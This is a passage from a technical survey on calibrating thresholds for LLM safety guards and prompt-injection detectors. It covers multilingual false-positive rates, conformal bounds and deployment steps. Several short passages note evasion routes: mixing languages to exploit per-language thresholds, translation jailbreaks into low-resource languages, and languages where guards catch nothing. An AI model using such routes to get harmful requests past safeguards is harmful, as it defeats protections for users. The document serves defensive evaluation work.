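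Tehabsim and colleagues tried to improve MTK's detection of an attack it missed by replacing 200 of its malicious examples with examples of that attack, and then reset the threshold. On Llama-3, detection of that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection of the targeted attack fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and average detection of the others fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. Replacing examples with ordinary malicious ones had much smaller effects, so the type of example was responsible.

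Even randomly redrawing the examples could change detection of this attack on Mistral from zero to 100%. The random seeds in MTK's published settings also gave unusually good results. Among about 50 runs, they ranked first by average AUROC on three of the models and second on the other. Tehabsim and colleagues don't speculate about why. A deployer who builds its own bank of examples should expect weaker results.

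### Separating ranking, calibration and threshold transfer

When a guard does worse on new data, it may have become worse at scoring harmful prompts above harmless ones, its scores may no longer match how often prompts are actually harmful, or the old threshold may be in the wrong place. Luo and colleagues measured these three problems separately for a detector that uses a model's attention to a short inserted sequence. They trained it on prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and tested it on other BeaverTails prompts, on paraphrases, and on WildJailbreak, which contains harmful and harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks.

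| Test prompts | AUROC | Expected calibration error | F1 at the old threshold | F1 after moving the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.985 | 4.5% | 0.925 | 0.937 |
| Paraphrases | 0.858 | 20.3% | 0.734 | 0.769 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.850 | 36.6% | 0.559 | 0.664 |

The detector ranked paraphrases and WildJailbreak prompts about equally well, but the old threshold did far worse on WildJailbreak. Changing only the threshold raised F1 by 0.105 on WildJailbreak and by 0.035 on paraphrases.

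F1 depends on the base rate, so some of the remaining shortfall isn't due to the detector. When Luo and colleagues reweighted every dataset so that harmful prompts made up half of it, the best F1 any threshold could achieve on WildJailbreak rose from 0.678 to 0.796. The best threshold from BeaverTails came within 0.006 of that. The base rate therefore explains much of this detector's low F1, and using the BeaverTails threshold on WildJailbreak loses almost no F1 once the base rates are equal.

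That didn't hold for all the scores they tested. After reweighting for the base rate alone, three of the six types came within 0.01 of the best F1. The other three, including a HiddenDetect-style score and one based on refusal signals, still fell short by 0.10 to 0.31.

Better calibration on the original data also helped with WildJailbreak. Luo and colleagues fitted Platt scaling, which stretches and shifts the log-odds of every score, on BeaverTails alone. The resulting threshold reached an F1 of 0.667 on WildJailbreak without using any labels from that dataset. But the same correction raised the calibration error from 4.1% to 17.1% on English prompts from their translation test, which the detector had handled well before. When they encoded both harmful and benign prompts in base64, AUROC fell to 0.51, which no correction to scores or thresholds can fix.

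Their test of a false-positive budget went wrong in the opposite direction from Tehabsim and colleagues'. They used 500 safe BeaverTails prompts to set a threshold meant to flag 1% of safe prompts. It flagged 1.2% of other safe BeaverTails prompts but only 0.2% of safe WildJailbreak prompts, and it caught 3% of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts. A threshold that flagged 1% of the safe WildJailbreak prompts would have caught 25% of the harmful ones. This failure is easier to overlook because users don't complain about too few false alarms. A deployer whose live false-positive rate is well under budget may be missing most of the harmful prompts it could catch within that budget.

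### Thresholds chosen by F1 and then frozen

Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, studied detectors for prompt injection, in which an attacker's text tries to override a model's instructions. They tested detectors ranging from word counts to fine-tuned language models. They chose each threshold by macro-F1 (the average of the F1 for attacks and the F1 for benign prompts) on 149 validation prompts and kept it fixed on three new test sets. The first mixed harmful requests with ordinary instructions, the second mixed injections with benign prompts that contain attack-like words, and the third was a standard injection benchmark.

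| Detector | Original test set | Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | Injections and benign lookalikes | Standard injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| RoBERTa | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| DeBERTa | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The simplest detector, which uses word counts, went from worst to best on the set with benign lookalikes. But when thresholds were reset on that set for a strict 1% false-positive rate, it caught 23% of attacks, while DeBERTa caught 35%.

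On the standard injections, choosing a detector by macro-F1 at the frozen thresholds would have meant picking the one that catches fewer attacks at a 5% false-positive rate. A hybrid of text embeddings and hand-written rules had a macro-F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.64 for RoBERTa. But RoBERTa ranked prompts better, with an AUROC of 0.84 compared with 0.80, and at a 5% false-positive rate it caught 31% of attacks while the hybrid caught 24%.

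Akinrele and Gowda suspect poor calibration but didn't measure it. Their results also don't isolate the effect of the change in benign prompts, because the attacks changed too, and their share fell from 72% of the validation set to half of each new set. They don't report the false-positive rates at the frozen thresholds, which would be the most useful numbers for a deployer. The validation set had only 41 benign prompts, too few to set a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, because each false alarm changes the measured rate by 2.4 percentage points.

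They also tested LLM Guard's injection scanner, an off-the-shelf text classifier, without retraining it. At a 5% false-positive rate, it caught 33% of the standard injections, more than their own detectors did, but only 0.3% of the injections mixed with benign lookalikes. They set each threshold on the test set itself, so the second result means the scanner failed to rank attacks above benign prompts that look like them, which a new threshold wouldn't fix.

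### From public chat logs to private traffic

None of these tests used the commercial classifiers that protect Claude or ChatGPT. Tehabsim and colleagues used models with seven or eight billion parameters, the newest from 2024, and had to adapt some detectors to run on them. Their exact rates probably won't carry over to a large text guard. But the cause is more general, because any threshold set at a quantile of benign scores depends on which benign prompts were scored. Karne's guards also include one with 120 billion parameters.

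A company with its own production traffic can avoid most of the problem by measuring false positives on that traffic, as Anthropic did for its Constitutional Classifiers. Deployers that download a guard model and rely on its documented threshold or error rate are most at risk, and they may have no logs before launch.

Public chat logs are an imperfect substitute for a product's own prompts. A threshold from ToxicChat or WildChat could be too low for a hospital and too high for a payroll helpdesk, which would then miss attacks it could have caught within its budget. Tehabsim and colleagues found that thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, but still not exactly. Karne's thresholds were off by a factor of 2 to 3.6 between two public chatbots, and a private product with specialised users could easily differ from both by more.

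## Setting thresholds for several languages

A guard can behave differently in Tamil than in English for three reasons. It may be worse at ranking harmful Tamil requests above benign ones. It may rank them equally well but give Tamil requests higher or lower scores overall. Or the share of harmful requests may differ between the two languages. A separate threshold for Tamil fully corrects only the second problem.

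| Difference between the languages | How it shows | What a separate threshold can do |
|---|---|---|
| Worse ranking | Lower AUROC | Trade misses for false flags, but not reduce both |
| Higher or lower scores | Similar AUROC, different error rates at the same threshold | Restore the original error rates |
| Different base rate | Similar error rates, different precision | Change precision, but only by changing the error rates |

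The first two often occur together. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 typed decision models in 14 languages on tasks ranging from reading comprehension to content safety. For each model they found the confidence threshold at which 95% of the accepted English answers were correct. At the same threshold, only 90% of the accepted Tamil answers were correct, because the models' confidence had fallen by less than their accuracy. A higher threshold brought Tamil back to 95% but accepted only 60% of the Tamil answers, compared with 85% of the English ones, because confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well in Tamil (AUROC 0.853, against 0.895 in English).

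If a classifier does poorly at ranking harmful requests above harmless ones in some language, switching to a different model may help more than any change of threshold. The eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy in Tamil, while the other 17 lost 3 to 6.

### What a pooled rate hides

Suppose 95% of a deployment's benign requests are in English and 5% are in Tamil, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the English ones and 6% of the Tamil ones. The pooled false-positive rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 6%, or 1.25%. A deployer with a limit of 1.5% on the pooled rate would see no problem, although the classifier flags benign Tamil requests six times as often as benign English ones. If the Tamil rate doubled to 12%, the pooled rate would rise only to 1.55%.

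Differences of this size do occur. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) ran the guard Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B on a small chat model's answers to about 250 harmless XSTest prompts in each of four languages. The guard flagged 1.6% of the answers in English, 4.8% in Chinese, 5.6% in Korean and 10.4% in Swahili. Some of the flagged answers may have been harmful, and if the chat model writes poor Swahili, that could confuse any guard. Still, the gap between 26 flags in Swahili and four in English is too large to attribute to chance.

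Many evaluations don't report false-positive rates for each language. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares guards in 13 language settings and gives F1 scores for each language, but its main results pool the false-positive rates. For example, PolyGuard-Qwen flagged 22% of the benign queries in the simplest set. If each setting contributed the same number of queries, that could mean 22% in every setting, or 10% in eleven settings and 88% in the other two.

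Testing the whole chatbot can mislead in another way, because the main model may refuse more in some languages. In *IndicSafe* (2026), Mistral-7B refused 61.6% of harmless Punjabi prompts without a guard.

### SEA-SafeguardBench

Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed figures by language in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, which covers English, Indonesian, Malay, Thai, Vietnamese, Tagalog, Tamil and Burmese. They tested specialised guards (including ShieldGemma, several Llama Guards, PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard), general language models instructed to act as guards, and commercial moderation services. The general part of the benchmark has the same 600 prompts in every language, and bilingual annotators corrected the machine translations. The published rates are consistent with a split of 349 harmful prompts and 251 benign ones.

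That split, together with the published F1 scores and false-positive rates, also lets us calculate the share of harmful prompts each guard caught. Random scores would give an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) of about 58% here.

| Guard and language | AUPRC | Benign prompts flagged | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B, English | 83.1% | 5.2% | about 30% |
| ShieldGemma 2B, Malay | 82.2% | 4.0% | about 20% |
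| Llama Guard 4, English | 92.6% | 9.2% | about 70% |
| Llama Guard 4, Tamil | 76.2% | 45.4% | about 76% |
| OpenAI Moderation, English | 88.0% | 5.2% | about 54% |
| OpenAI Moderation, Burmese | 58.3% | 0% | 0% |

ShieldGemma 2B ranks Malay prompts almost as well as English ones but gives the harmful ones lower scores, so a lower threshold for Malay would probably recover most of the difference in harmful prompts caught. In Tamil, Llama Guard 4 ranks prompts less well than in English and also scores harmless ones too high. A higher threshold would cut its false flags, but it would then catch fewer harmful prompts than it does in English. OpenAI's service has the lowest false-positive rate in the table, zero in Burmese, because it flagged nothing in that language. It also ranked the Burmese prompts no better than chance, so no threshold would help.

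Tasawong and colleagues also varied the threshold. ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B reached their highest F1 at around 0.1 and did worse at the usual 0.5. Changing the threshold had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, a general-purpose model used as a guard. It flagged 44% of benign English prompts and 71% of benign Burmese ones, and a deployer could do little to lower those rates by adjusting the threshold.

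The threshold that maximizes F1 depends on the benchmark's share of harmful items, so a threshold of 0.1 isn't a recommendation for live traffic. At that threshold, the probability that a prompt is harmful is half the best F1. If the best F1 is about 0.8, prompts that scored near 0.1 were harmful about 40% of the time on this benchmark, so these guards' scores were far too low as probabilities there. In traffic where 0.1% of prompts are harmful and nothing else differs, prompts with the same scores would be harmful about 0.05% of the time.

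Some failures depend on culture more than on language. The guards had little trouble with prompts that merely mention local people and places. But for prompts that require knowledge of local taboos, such as whether a visitor may touch a Buddhist monk, the average AUPRC was about 36 points lower than for the general prompts. Part of this drop probably reflects a lower share of harmful prompts, since Tasawong and colleagues counted prompts labelled "sensitive" as safe and this subset has more of them. The drop was almost the same in English as in the other languages, so vocabulary alone can't explain it, and choosing a threshold for each language can't fix it.

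### Separate thresholds and the labels they need

Two studies from 2026 compared using a single threshold across many languages with using separate thresholds. Both concern general classification, not safety, and in both the threshold determines whether the system acts on its own answer or passes the item to a person.

Vangala and Vangala (2026) argue for separate thresholds in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*. They trained low-compute classifiers to sort news articles by topic in 16 languages and tweets by sentiment in 12, and set thresholds meant to keep the correct label among the system's candidates for 90% of items. The system acts alone only when one candidate is left. With one threshold pooled across languages, the news classifier kept the correct label for 90.2% of articles on average, but only 77.5% in Somali and 83.7% in Tigrinya. Separate thresholds brought every news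 language to between 89.1% and 91.0%.

Under the pooled threshold, 79.5% of the automatic Somali labels were correct. A separate threshold for Somali raised this to 94.4%, but it also raised the share of Somali articles that went to a person from 9.5% to 42.9%. The automatic labels were more accurate because more of the low-confidence predictions were left to a person, not because the classifier had improved at Somali.

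Vangala and Vangala consider 100 to 200 labels per language enough. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*. They gave three commercial decision models 1,000 voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages. At a shared threshold of 0.9, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna handled 59% of the English requests automatically, 36% of the Swahili ones and 27% of the Javanese ones. They then fitted a threshold to each language, aiming for at most 5% errors among the requests handled automatically, and checked it on other requests. They also tried a stricter procedure, which accepts a threshold only if a statistical test shows with 90% confidence that it meets the 5% limit. The ranges below cover the three models.

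| Labels per language | Fitted thresholds that exceeded the 5% budget | Cases where the strict procedure found a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 83 | 54–62% | 0–4% |
| 150 | 53–59% | 2–30% |
| 300 | 50–53% | 11–63% |
| 500 | 49–53% | 18–87% |

The middle column barely improves because a threshold that only just meets a limit on the sample used to set it can easily exceed that limit on other data, as Tong, Feng and Li explained for limits on false positives. Extra labels mostly make the overshoot smaller.

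The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to. Vangala and Vangala's average was close to 90% even with 20 labels, but with 100 labels the result for a single deployment had a standard deviation of about 3 points. If those results follow a bell curve, half of all deployments fall short of 90% and one in six falls below 87%. A hundred labels may be enough for a deployer who wants to be roughly right in each language, but not for one who has promised to stay within a limit. A guard with a false-positive limit of 1% needs even more labels, because only about one benign request in a hundred scores above its threshold.

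The labels also have to come from text that resembles what the classifier will see in deployment. When Vangala and Vangala set thresholds on the official development tweets and tested them on the official test tweets, Moroccan Arabic reached only 79.8%, compared with 90% on random splits of the same data. Du and colleagues found that machine-translating an English test set makes the task too easy. On the same Tamil reading questions, models scored 15.3 points below English when people had done the translation and 6.2 points below when a language model had. The loss can be much larger in safety tasks. On toxicity items translated by people, accuracy fell by 37 points in Swahili.

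### Languages with few labels

A deployer who can't label several hundred requests in a language can still set a threshold from the guard's scores on unlabelled traffic. If 0.1% of Tamil requests are harmful, a threshold that flags 1% of all Tamil traffic must have a false-positive rate between about 0.9% and 1%, whichever requests it flags. This keeps wrong flags within a budget, but it doesn't measure how much harm the guard misses. If attackers favoured the language, so that 1% of requests were harmful, and the guard caught most of them, nearly all the flags would be correct and the threshold would be much higher than the budget required.

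Another option is to set one cautious threshold for all the languages with few labels, but the deployer then has to choose between avoiding false flags and avoiding misses. A high threshold would reduce Llama Guard 4's false flags in Tamil, but it would make ShieldGemma 2B miss even more harmful requests in Malay. Because benign scores can run high in one language and low in another, a single threshold will probably be too high for some languages and too low for others.

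Grouping related languages is more promising, though the evidence is indirect. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) sorted 100 languages into eight clusters by how a multilingual language model represents them, and trained a guard on 13 of the languages. Separately, they compared guards trained on Hindi, Chinese, or both. On languages in Hindi's cluster, the Hindi-trained guard had an average F1 of 86.3%, against 82.7% for the Chinese-trained one. In the Chinese cluster, the Chinese-trained guard led only narrowly, with 85.8% against 85.1%. The guard trained on both languages beat the other two in each cluster. These tests used machine-translated prompts and measured F1, so they don't show that related languages can share a threshold. A shared alphabet isn't a reliable guide to grouping. Icelandic, which uses Latin script, had the lowest average of the 11 less common languages in the tests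 of the larger *CREST* guard. A group threshold can also hide poor performance on one language, as a global threshold does, so the deployer should at least compare flag rates within the group.

Translating requests into English before scoring them would let a deployer reuse its English threshold. Yao and colleagues tried this with their voice-assistant requests. Among items that a model answered correctly in both languages, the English version had cleared the 0.9 threshold 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points more often, and translation cut that gap to between 0.8 and 1.4 points. Translation helped less when every language had to meet the 5% error target, cutting English's lead in the share of requests handled from 17–19 points to 7–14. It could also increase errors. For gpt-6-luna, the error rate among handled Swahili requests rose from 5.8% to 7.1%. Harmful requests may be harder to translate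 than voice-assistant requests such as asking for the time, because threats and drug deals often rely on slang whose meaning a translator may lose or misread. Translation also adds a delay and a cost to every request.

The last option is to send uncertain cases to people. This was necessary for Vangala and Vangala's tweet classifier on Oromo, a language it had not been trained on. Under the pooled threshold, it labelled 9.3% of Oromo tweets without human review and got 33.8% of those right, about chance with three possible labels. A threshold fitted to Oromo sent 96.8% of the tweets to a person. If a guard handled a million requests a day, 5% of them in such a language, the same rate would send about 48,000 requests a day to reviewers who read it. Few deployers could staff this, so most would have to limit review to the most dangerous subjects or admit that they don't really support the language.

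### Mixed text and misidentified languages

Separate thresholds require the system to identify the language of each request. Vangala and Vangala note that language identification is weaker for languages with little data, which have the most to gain from their own threshold. Suppose a deployer resets Llama Guard 4's threshold so that it flags 2% of benign Tamil requests, but the system mistakes a tenth of them for English and applies the old threshold, which flags 45.4%. The overall rate for benign Tamil requests is then 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 45.4%, or 6.3%, over three times the target.

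Many people also mix languages within a message, and attackers do it on purpose. Zhao and colleagues tested guards on MultiJail, whose harmful prompts each use one language, and on CSRT, whose harmful prompts switch between languages. Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B's F1 was 0.77 on MultiJail and 0.56 on CSRT. Because both sets contain only harmful prompts, those scores mean that it caught about 63% and 39% of them. Other guards scored higher on CSRT. PolyGuard-Qwen's F1 was 0.78 on MultiJail and 0.81 on CSRT, and Bansal and Mishra report more than 0.92 on CSRT for both versions of their guard. Without benign prompts, the results don't show how often these guards flag ordinary bilingual users.

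Attackers can also exploit thresholds that depend on language. If Tamil has a higher threshold than English, adding a few Tamil sentences to an English request might get it past the classifier. A deployer can prevent this by applying the lowest threshold of any language in the message, but Tamil speakers who mix in English would then get the false flags that the separate threshold was meant to remove. Scoring each language's part separately avoids some of this, although each half of a request split across two languages may look harmless.

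### Equal false-positive rates or equal precision

A deployer that wants to treat language groups fairly could give them the same false-positive rate or the same precision. It usually can't do both if the base rates differ, for example if 0.1% of requests in language A are harmful and 1% in language B. This is because the odds that a flag is correct equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds.

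| Aim | False-positive rate, A and B | True-positive rate, A and B | Precision, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 2% and 2% | 90% and 90% | 4.3% and 31% |
| Equal precision and detection | 0.2% and 2% | 90% and 90% | 31% and 31% |
| Equal precision and false positives | 2% and 2% | 90% and 9% | 4.3% and 4.3% |

The second row requires a much better guard in language A than in language B. The third row is possible only if the deployer deliberately ignores most of the harm in language B, which nobody would defend.

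With equal false-positive rates, someone with a harmless request runs the same risk of being blocked in either language. Equal precision would make that risk depend on how many other people send harmful requests in the same language, which seems hard to justify to the person blocked. A deployer can also check false-positive rates without knowing the base rates.

The argument for equal precision is stronger when a flag has serious consequences for an account. A reviewer used to seeing one correct flag in three in language B may trust the flags in language A too much. A reasonable compromise is to cap the false-positive rate for blocking in every language and require a minimum precision before closing accounts.

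Neither measure covers the harm that a guard misses. OpenAI's service would pass any false-positive test in Burmese while leaving Burmese speakers unprotected, and attackers could exploit that gap. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts a 2023 experiment by Yong, Menghini and Bach in which translating unsafe English prompts into languages with little training data raised the rate at which they bypassed a widely used model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. A deployer that equalises false-positive rates should therefore also compare true-positive rates and tell users in which languages the guard barely works.

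A biased guard can also distort estimates of how common harmful requests are in each language. If a deployer assumed that all of Llama Guard 4's flags were correct, they would conclude that nearly half of all Tamil requests are harmful. Someone could then cite that figure to justify keeping the threshold for Tamil low.

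## Resetting the threshold for one deployment, step by step

A threshold set on a benchmark or another company's chat logs can be badly wrong, so a deployer should set one from its own traffic. The steps below assume the deployer has already chosen a false-positive budget, here 1%.

| Step | Usual mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the policy and labelling guide | Changing a rule halfway through | Early and late labels disagree on similar requests |
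| 2. Run the guard without acting on its flags | Using only requests that an active guard let through | The live flag rate is far above the forecast |
| 3. Sample the logs | Taking one busy day or a few heavy users | Another week's sample gives a very different threshold |
| 4. Label the sample | Treating unlabelled requests as benign | Nearly all flags turn out to be correct |
| 5. Set the threshold | Ignoring tied scores | The flag rate jumps past the budget |
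| 6. Bound its error | Testing on the sample that set the threshold | A fresh sample gives a higher false-positive rate |
| 7. Check subgroups | Looking only at the pooled rate | Complaints come from one language or profession |
| 8. Release gradually | Assigning requests, instead of accounts, to the new threshold | Blocked users resend a request until it passes |
| 9. Record the data and the decision | Saving only the threshold | Nobody can reproduce it after an update |

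### Collecting the requests

The labelling guide comes first because every later number depends on it. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe how OpenAI built its moderation classifier. They found that imprecise instructions forced annotators to rely on their own judgement, and the resulting inconsistent labels impaired the classifier. Their policy counts "I will kill you" as violence, but they note that the sentence may be acceptable in fiction. A deployer with many novelists among its users needs to decide how to label such sentences in fiction before anyone labels a request.

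The deployer then runs the guard on live traffic and stores the scores without blocking anything. One vendor, Moderation API, offers a "shadow flag" setting. If an older guard is already protecting users, it can stay on while the new one only records scores.

The sample has to include requests that the older guard blocked. Suppose a guard currently blocks 2% of benign requests, and the deployer resets its threshold using only requests that got through. The sample then lacks the 2% of benign requests with the highest scores, so a threshold that flags 1% of the benign requests in the sample will flag about 3% of all benign requests. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) warns of a similar bias in email filtering, where the messages known to be legitimate are those that a filter cleared, an analyst reviewed or a customer confirmed.

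A random sample should cover at least a full week and many accounts. The formulas below treat requests as independent, but requests from the same account usually aren't. If 10,000 requests come from 500 accounts with 20 each, and the correlation between flags within an account is 0.2, the sample is about as informative as 2,100 independent requests. Taking one request per account avoids this but gives heavy users too little weight. It is better to keep all the requests and estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole accounts.

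### Labelling

Setting the threshold so that the guard flags 1% of all traffic requires no labels. The result is close to a 1% false-positive rate when 0.1% of requests are harmful, but not when 2% are. A million requests then include 20,000 harmful ones, but the guard flags only 10,000 requests, so even a perfect guard would miss half the harmful ones. A more realistic guard might make 9,000 correct flags and 1,000 false ones. Its false-positive rate would be about 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% the deployer was willing to accept.

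Reviewers don't have to label the whole sample, because only the highest-scoring benign requests affect the threshold. They can sort 10,000 requests by score and read down from the top until they have counted about 100 benign ones. At a base rate of 0.1%, they will read at most about 110 requests, and at 2%, about 300. It's best to hide the scores from reviewers and mix in some low-scoring requests, or they may start labeling benign requests as harmful.

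Reviewers will often disagree about requests near the threshold. The deployer can calculate the threshold twice, counting the disputed requests first as benign and then as harmful. If the two results are far apart, clarifying the policy will help more than a larger sample. The deployer can also keep the disagreement in the data by labeling each request with the share of reviewers who considered it harmful. Google trained its Perspective API, which scores online comments, on labels of this kind. According to ModsysML's *Google*, which reproduces Google's guidance, a comment that 6 of 10 raters considered toxic received a label of 0.6.

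Simple agreement is a poor check on labels when harm is rare, because a reviewer who labels everything benign will agree with an auditor almost every time. Markov and colleagues instead audited ten items that annotators had labelled undesired in each category and ten that the classifier had scored above 50%. Auditing the second group can reveal harm that annotators overlooked, but only if the classifier recognised it. They also trained a classifier on each half of their data, used it to check the labels in the other half, and audited a random portion of the items where the classifier and the label disagreed. If more than 30% of the audited labels were wrong, annotators relabelled all the disputed items.

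Privacy rules can limit all of these steps. Markov and colleagues masked personal information before scoring the logs. Masking may change the scores, so a deployer that masks should preferably score the original text first and show reviewers the masked version. If customers don't allow their text to be stored, the deployer can still score their requests as they arrive and keep the scores, which is enough to measure the flag rate but not how many flags are wrong. Hospitals and law firms are probably among the most likely to forbid storage, and their benign requests may score unusually high. A threshold set using the remaining customers' requests would then be too low for them. Requests from consenting users or realistic prompts written by staff can partly replace the missing text, though neither is a random sample.

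### Setting the threshold from benign scores

The quantile method ranks the benign scores and puts the threshold where the budgeted share of them lies above it. With 10,000 benign prompts and a 1% budget, that is just below the 100th-highest score. The true false-positive rate at this threshold will differ from 1% by chance, with a standard error of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n}}$$

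where α is the budget and n the number of benign prompts. For a 1% budget, 200 prompts give a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, which is almost as large as the budget itself, and 10,000 give 0.1.

Tied scores can cause a much larger error. Bista and colleagues compared three phishing and spam classifiers, with a target false-positive rate of 1%. One was BERT, a small model they had fine-tuned for the task. The others were the general-purpose models Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which nearly always gave round numbers such as 0.8 or 0.95 when asked for a probability. The table compares a threshold from an ordinary validation set with one from a conformal method, which adds a small margin and counts ties against the threshold.

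| Classifier | Distinct scores | Validation threshold: false positives, recall | Conformal threshold: false positives, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8%, 99.6% | 0.6%, 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0%, 93.8% | 0.8%, 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5%, 88.7% | 0.1%, 56.4% |

Claude's rate was four times the target, probably because the quantile fell inside a large block of tied scores and the rule flagged the whole block. Chance can't explain the gap, because the validation set had 1,705 legitimate emails, and a threshold that flagged at most 17 of them would hardly ever flag 4% of similar emails. If ties are the cause, a deployer could avoid most of the problem by counting how many benign prompts the threshold flags. Bista and colleagues point out that a raw threshold can match the conformal one exactly, because both use the same ranking.

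Neither method can split a group of tied scores, so GPT-4o had no usable operating point between false-positive rates of 0.1% and 1.5%. Averaging several runs gives finer scores. With some randomness in its answers, GPT-4o gave 33 distinct scores in one run, and averaging three runs gave 105. At a false-positive rate of about 0.5% in both cases, recall rose from 28.5% to 73.2%, but each email cost three times as much to score.

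The deployer has to freeze the whole scoring procedure, including the prompt and any averaging, before collecting the scores used to set the threshold. Bista and colleagues also keep the examples behind these scores separate from the training and validation data. Otherwise the guard may score familiar benign text too low.

### Bounding the false-positive rate

A threshold that flags exactly 1% of a benign sample has roughly an even chance of flagging more than 1% of later benign traffic. Tong, Feng and Li simulated this in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, using a 5% cap on the false positive rate. Only about half of 1,000 thresholds kept the rate under the cap, and choosing thresholds by cross-validation did no better.

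One remedy is to fix the threshold, test it on a fresh benign sample and calculate an exact binomial bound. The 95% upper bound is the highest false-positive rate at which so few flags would still have a 5% chance of occurring. If the true rate is r, the chance of no flags among n benign prompts is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% with r at 0.1% gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

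A deployer needs about 3,000 benign prompts, none of them flagged, to show with 95% confidence that a guard's false positive rate is at most 0.1%. One flag raises that upper bound to 0.16%. The test is demanding, because a guard with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would still fail 78% of the time by flagging at least one prompt. The bound assumes that the prompts are independent random draws from the traffic the guard will receive and were not used to choose the threshold.

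Tong, Feng and Li's order-statistic method builds the margin into the choice of threshold, so it doesn't require a second sample. The deployer ranks n benign scores from lowest to highest and considers using the k-th as the threshold, flagging only requests that score above it. The chance that the true false-positive rate exceeds the budget α is at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-k} \binom{n}{i}\,\alpha^{i}\,(1-\alpha)^{n-i}$$

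This is the chance that at most n − k of the n benign scores fall in the highest α of the true distribution, which would make the k-th score too low a threshold. The deployer picks the smallest k for which this sum is at most 5%. For a 1% budget, the method needs at least 299 benign prompts, because with fewer, even the highest score doesn't meet the 5% limit. The method assumes that the benign prompts are independent and come from the same distribution as future benign traffic, but it assumes nothing about the shape of that distribution.

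Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee and leaves a smaller margin. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start with a loss for each item, such as 1 for a wrongly flagged prompt and 0 for a correctly passed one. They choose the least cautious setting that would keep the average loss within budget even if one more item had the worst possible loss. For false positives, this means the lowest threshold that satisfies

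$$\frac{\text{benign prompts flagged} + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The method requires only exchangeability, a weaker condition than independence, which means that every ordering of the sample and the new request is equally likely. The loss must also be bounded and never increase as the setting becomes more cautious. False positives satisfy this because raising a threshold can't add a flag.

The guarantee is an average over both the new item and the sample used to set the threshold, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, so any particular threshold can exceed the budget. When Angelopoulos and colleagues used the method to outline polyps in medical images, they aimed to miss at most 10% of each polyp's pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the miss rate averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Many individual splits must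 have exceeded 10%, although some of that variation comes from the test images rather than the threshold.

The next table shows how many benign prompts each method lets the guard flag in the sample, for a 1% budget.

| Benign prompts | Plain quantile | Conformal risk control | Order statistic, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 1 | No threshold qualifies |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 99 | 83 |

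With 1,000 prompts, a conformal threshold still has about a 46% chance of exceeding the 1% budget. That may be fine for a company that sets hundreds of thresholds and cares about their average, but a deployer with one guard sets only one threshold. The order statistic seems the better choice for anyone who has promised to stay within a budget. On average, it uses only about half of the budget with 1,000 prompts and 84% with 10,000, so a larger sample lets the guard catch more harm.

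Harmful requests mislabelled as benign push the threshold up when they remain in the benign sample, which can make the margin too large. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) adjusts the order-statistic method for wrong labels by choosing a lower-ranked score as the threshold. The guarantee is then approximate, but the approximation improves with more data.

A precision floor requires a different method, because raising the threshold can either increase or decrease the share of flags that are wrong. At the hypothetical guard's high threshold, 600 of 1,199 daily flags are correct. If a slightly higher threshold removed ten correct flags and no false ones, precision would drop from 50.0% to 49.6%. The same problem arises in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026), where a model answers only the questions it is confident about. Angelopoulos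 and colleagues prove that their basic method can fail badly for losses that can rise or fall as the threshold goes up.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes an alternative called Learn-Then-Test. For each candidate threshold, the deployer tests whether the error rate could still be above the limit and accepts only thresholds that pass. The deployer also has to correct for running many tests, for example by testing the thresholds in an order fixed beforehand. This version works even if the error rate goes up and down as the threshold changes.

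None of these methods protects against a change in traffic. In Bista and colleagues' tests, a conformal threshold for a BERT classifier, set on one archive of legitimate email with a 1% target, flagged 2.1% of another archive.

### Estimating how much harm the guard misses

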